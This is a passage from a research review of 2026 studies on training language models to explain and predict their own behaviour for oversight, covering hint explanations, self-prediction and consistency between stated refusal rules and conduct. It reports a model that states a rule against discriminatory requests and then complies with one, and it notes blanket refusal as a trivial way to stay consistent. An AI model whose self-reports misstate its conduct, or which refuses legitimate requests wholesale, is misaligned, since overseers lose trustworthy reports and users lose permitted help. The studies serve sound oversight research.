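| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen made little use of any access it has to itself. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although about half of the answers did change.

In a third experiment, explainers described what kind of text, such as city names, activates a particular direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 74.1 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the copy, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The researchers feed the activations straight into the explainer, so the task is easier for a model with similar internal representations.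 The large Llama model scored only 63.9 when the layer that converts the activations to its own format started from random values instead of a trained conversion.

The copy had its largest advantage in the hint experiment, where the explainers received only text. It may have answered the question itself without the hint, which would usually reproduce the target's choice, including its mistakes. That would be a real advantage over Llama, which makes different mistakes, but it requires only running the same model again, not observing how it works. The comparison doesn't show which of these produced the advantage.

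### Explanations that keep up with the model

Li and colleagues left the target model unchanged. But training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the explanations in the training data may go out of date. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. The training explanation is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, the true explanation is that removing the hint would not change the answer.

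Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that trained models often gave the up-to-date explanation, although no training example contained it. Their loss was

L = L_explanation + λ·L_drift

where L_explanation covers explanations of the original model's behaviour. L_drift is the KL divergence between the original and current models' answer probabilities, so it penalizes changes in the answers themselves.

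The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat despite the penalty. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen3-8B's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% for verdicts on moral stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request from a user with a stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

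Guo and colleagues also looked for a connection between the answer and the explanation inside the network. They swapped activations between pairs of prompts at many positions and measured the effect on each. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Elton proposed a similar measurement for networks with a shared base.

The training explanations can contain many errors. The effect persisted when the researchers corrupted 30% of the explanations at every step, but disappeared at 40%. Explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour also worked, though only 53% were true of the original Qwen. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues think the effect depends mainly on the labels staying close enough to the model's current behaviour during training,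 though their test of different learning rates gave some evidence against this.

In a further experiment, Qwen also learned answers to nonsense questions from training data that included no explanations for them. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint on 90.5% of these questions and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A version trained on the same explanations but not on the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance level. But the nonsense questions had the same format as the ordinary ones, and each model trained on explanations for a single type of hint or framing. It is still unknown whether a model's explanations would stay accurate as its behaviour changes across different kinds of task.

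### Changing the rule or the conduct

If a model's stated rule and its conduct disagree, training can change either. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, give the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote that it would not respond to requests invoking stereotypes or discrimination. It then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Their method samples a rule and a response separately, scores how well they agree, and uses reinforcement learning to make agreement more likely. The loss is

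L = λ·L_behaviour + (1−λ)·L_explanation

With λ = 0 only the stated rules change, with λ = 1 only the responses change, and with λ = 0.5 both do.

They first tried this on a task where a formula can measure agreement between a model's statements and its behavior. A model learned to imitate 100 biased coins from sample flips, and for 50 of them it also learned to state the probability of heads. Consistency training then used 40 of the other 50 coins, without revealing their true probabilities. On the remaining ten coins, the fit between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62.

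The safety experiment used 756 requests, and a panel of language-model judges scored whether each response followed the stated rule. Afterwards an observer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the model would refuse new borderline requests, with and without reading the model's rules. The first column of the table gives the share of the observer's errors that the rules removed. For example, if the observer is right 60% of the time without the rules and 92% with them, the share is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8. A negative number means the observer made more errors with the rules than without them.

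| What training changed | Observer's errors removed | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 15% | 1–3% |
| Rules | 0.81 | under 15% | 3% |
| Rules and responses | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Responses | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

Improving the model's explanations was thus largely separate from improving its behavior. Training the responses made the model much safer, but its rules then predicted its behavior less accurately.

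The model might have become safer without the stated rules. In a related test, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under its own rules. The model refused 36% of them before training, 92% after training on the rules and 62% after training on the responses. A control model, whose judges scored its responses without reading any stated rule, refused slightly more than 62%.

A model could also easily be consistent in useless ways, such as by promising only to "be safe", or by refusing everything and accurately reporting that it does. Pres and colleagues had to ask for specific rules and penalize needless refusals to prevent this. The method also needs both requests that the model complies with and requests that it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied so readily that the training data contained few tests of its rules about refusing.

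### Predicting the effect of an edit

Hints and refusals cover only a small part of what a model might need to explain. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one of several common functions, such as "max", but only one of its five attempts did.

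Raw accuracy can be misleading on such questions. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score the improvement over a simple predictor that uses these frequencies but ignores the particular question. They trained three models by reinforcement learning on questions built from about 100 other datasets, and the average score rose in all three. Training on one kind of question often improved performance on others, though unevenly. Supervised training on the same data didn't transfer reliably. Training on simulated conversations with several turns improved two of the models and made Qwen3-8B worse.

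Karvonen and colleagues gathered more varied cases with a system called CHIVE. It samples a model's responses to real users' requests, and an AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

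Each investigation produced two kinds of training example. One is a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, with the measured result as the answer. The other is the investigator's open-ended explanation of the behaviour, which may be partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained separate copies of two models on each kind, then tested them on planted hints, which this training had not targeted. The table shows how accurately they recognized whether a hint had made a difference, averaged over two sets of questions. Guessing would score 50%.

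| Model | Yes-or-no prediction | Open-ended explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 50% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 76% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 55% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 64% | 68% |

Training on predictions helped both models, but training on explanations helped only the larger one. The larger model gained about as much from either kind of training, so the advantage of prediction on this test comes entirely from the smaller model.

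The evidence for prediction was clearer on new CHIVE cases, where models trained on predictions did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same transcripts. The trained explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported better results, perhaps because its models explained classifications of tabular data rather than odd behaviour on open-ended requests. A yes-or-no question is also easier than an explanation, because the possible cause is given and the model only has to judge it.

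The transfer to hints is still notable because earlier training had generalized only narrowly, for instance from one hint format to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that raised scores by 35 points on hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

CHIVE also reached a different result on privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then trained fresh copies of both on questions about Llama's. In each case, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Giving Opus tools that read the target's activations didn't improve Opus's predictions.

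Zeng and colleagues got mixed results. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, a model had an advantage when predicting itself.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage with nearly the same pair of models that Karvonen and colleagues used, but on a much narrower task. Each question in Li and colleagues' task had one known hint and a few possible answers, and a copy of the target could do well by answering the question again without the hint. A CHIVE question concerns one of thousands of behaviours, often in a long conversation, and the label depends on how the behaviour's frequency changes over many responses. To use the same approach on CHIVE, a model would have to work out several complete responses to an edited prompt before answering "yes" or "no". Guo and colleagues' evidence that explanations follow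 a model's own behaviour also comes from narrow tasks, including the same kind of hint question.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the difference. They note that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in 2024, using hints and a different pair of models, so the effect may be fragile. Or a broad task may need more data, because both models have to learn the target's general habits before any private knowledge would show.

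### Performance on the original task

Better explanations and self-predictions could be valuable for oversight even if the model's answers don't improve. Most of these experiments weren't designed to test whether the answers improve. Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed, so its performance could not change. Guo and colleagues' main results measure how far the answers moved, not whether they moved towards the right ones. Zeng and colleagues concentrate on how well models predict behaviour, as do Karvonen and colleagues.

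Pres and colleagues measured the original abilities directly, using 200 MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the untrained model's 62%, whether training changed the rules, the responses or both. That is too few questions to distinguish a small gain or loss from chance.

Training for self-prediction can also degrade a model's ability to think before answering. Karvonen and colleagues report that this happened to Qwen3-8B after ordinary training on their short answers. A penalty on drift, similar to Guo and colleagues', preserved that ability but did not make the predictions more accurate.

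*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer, but the model tended to be less certain about unfaithful answers.
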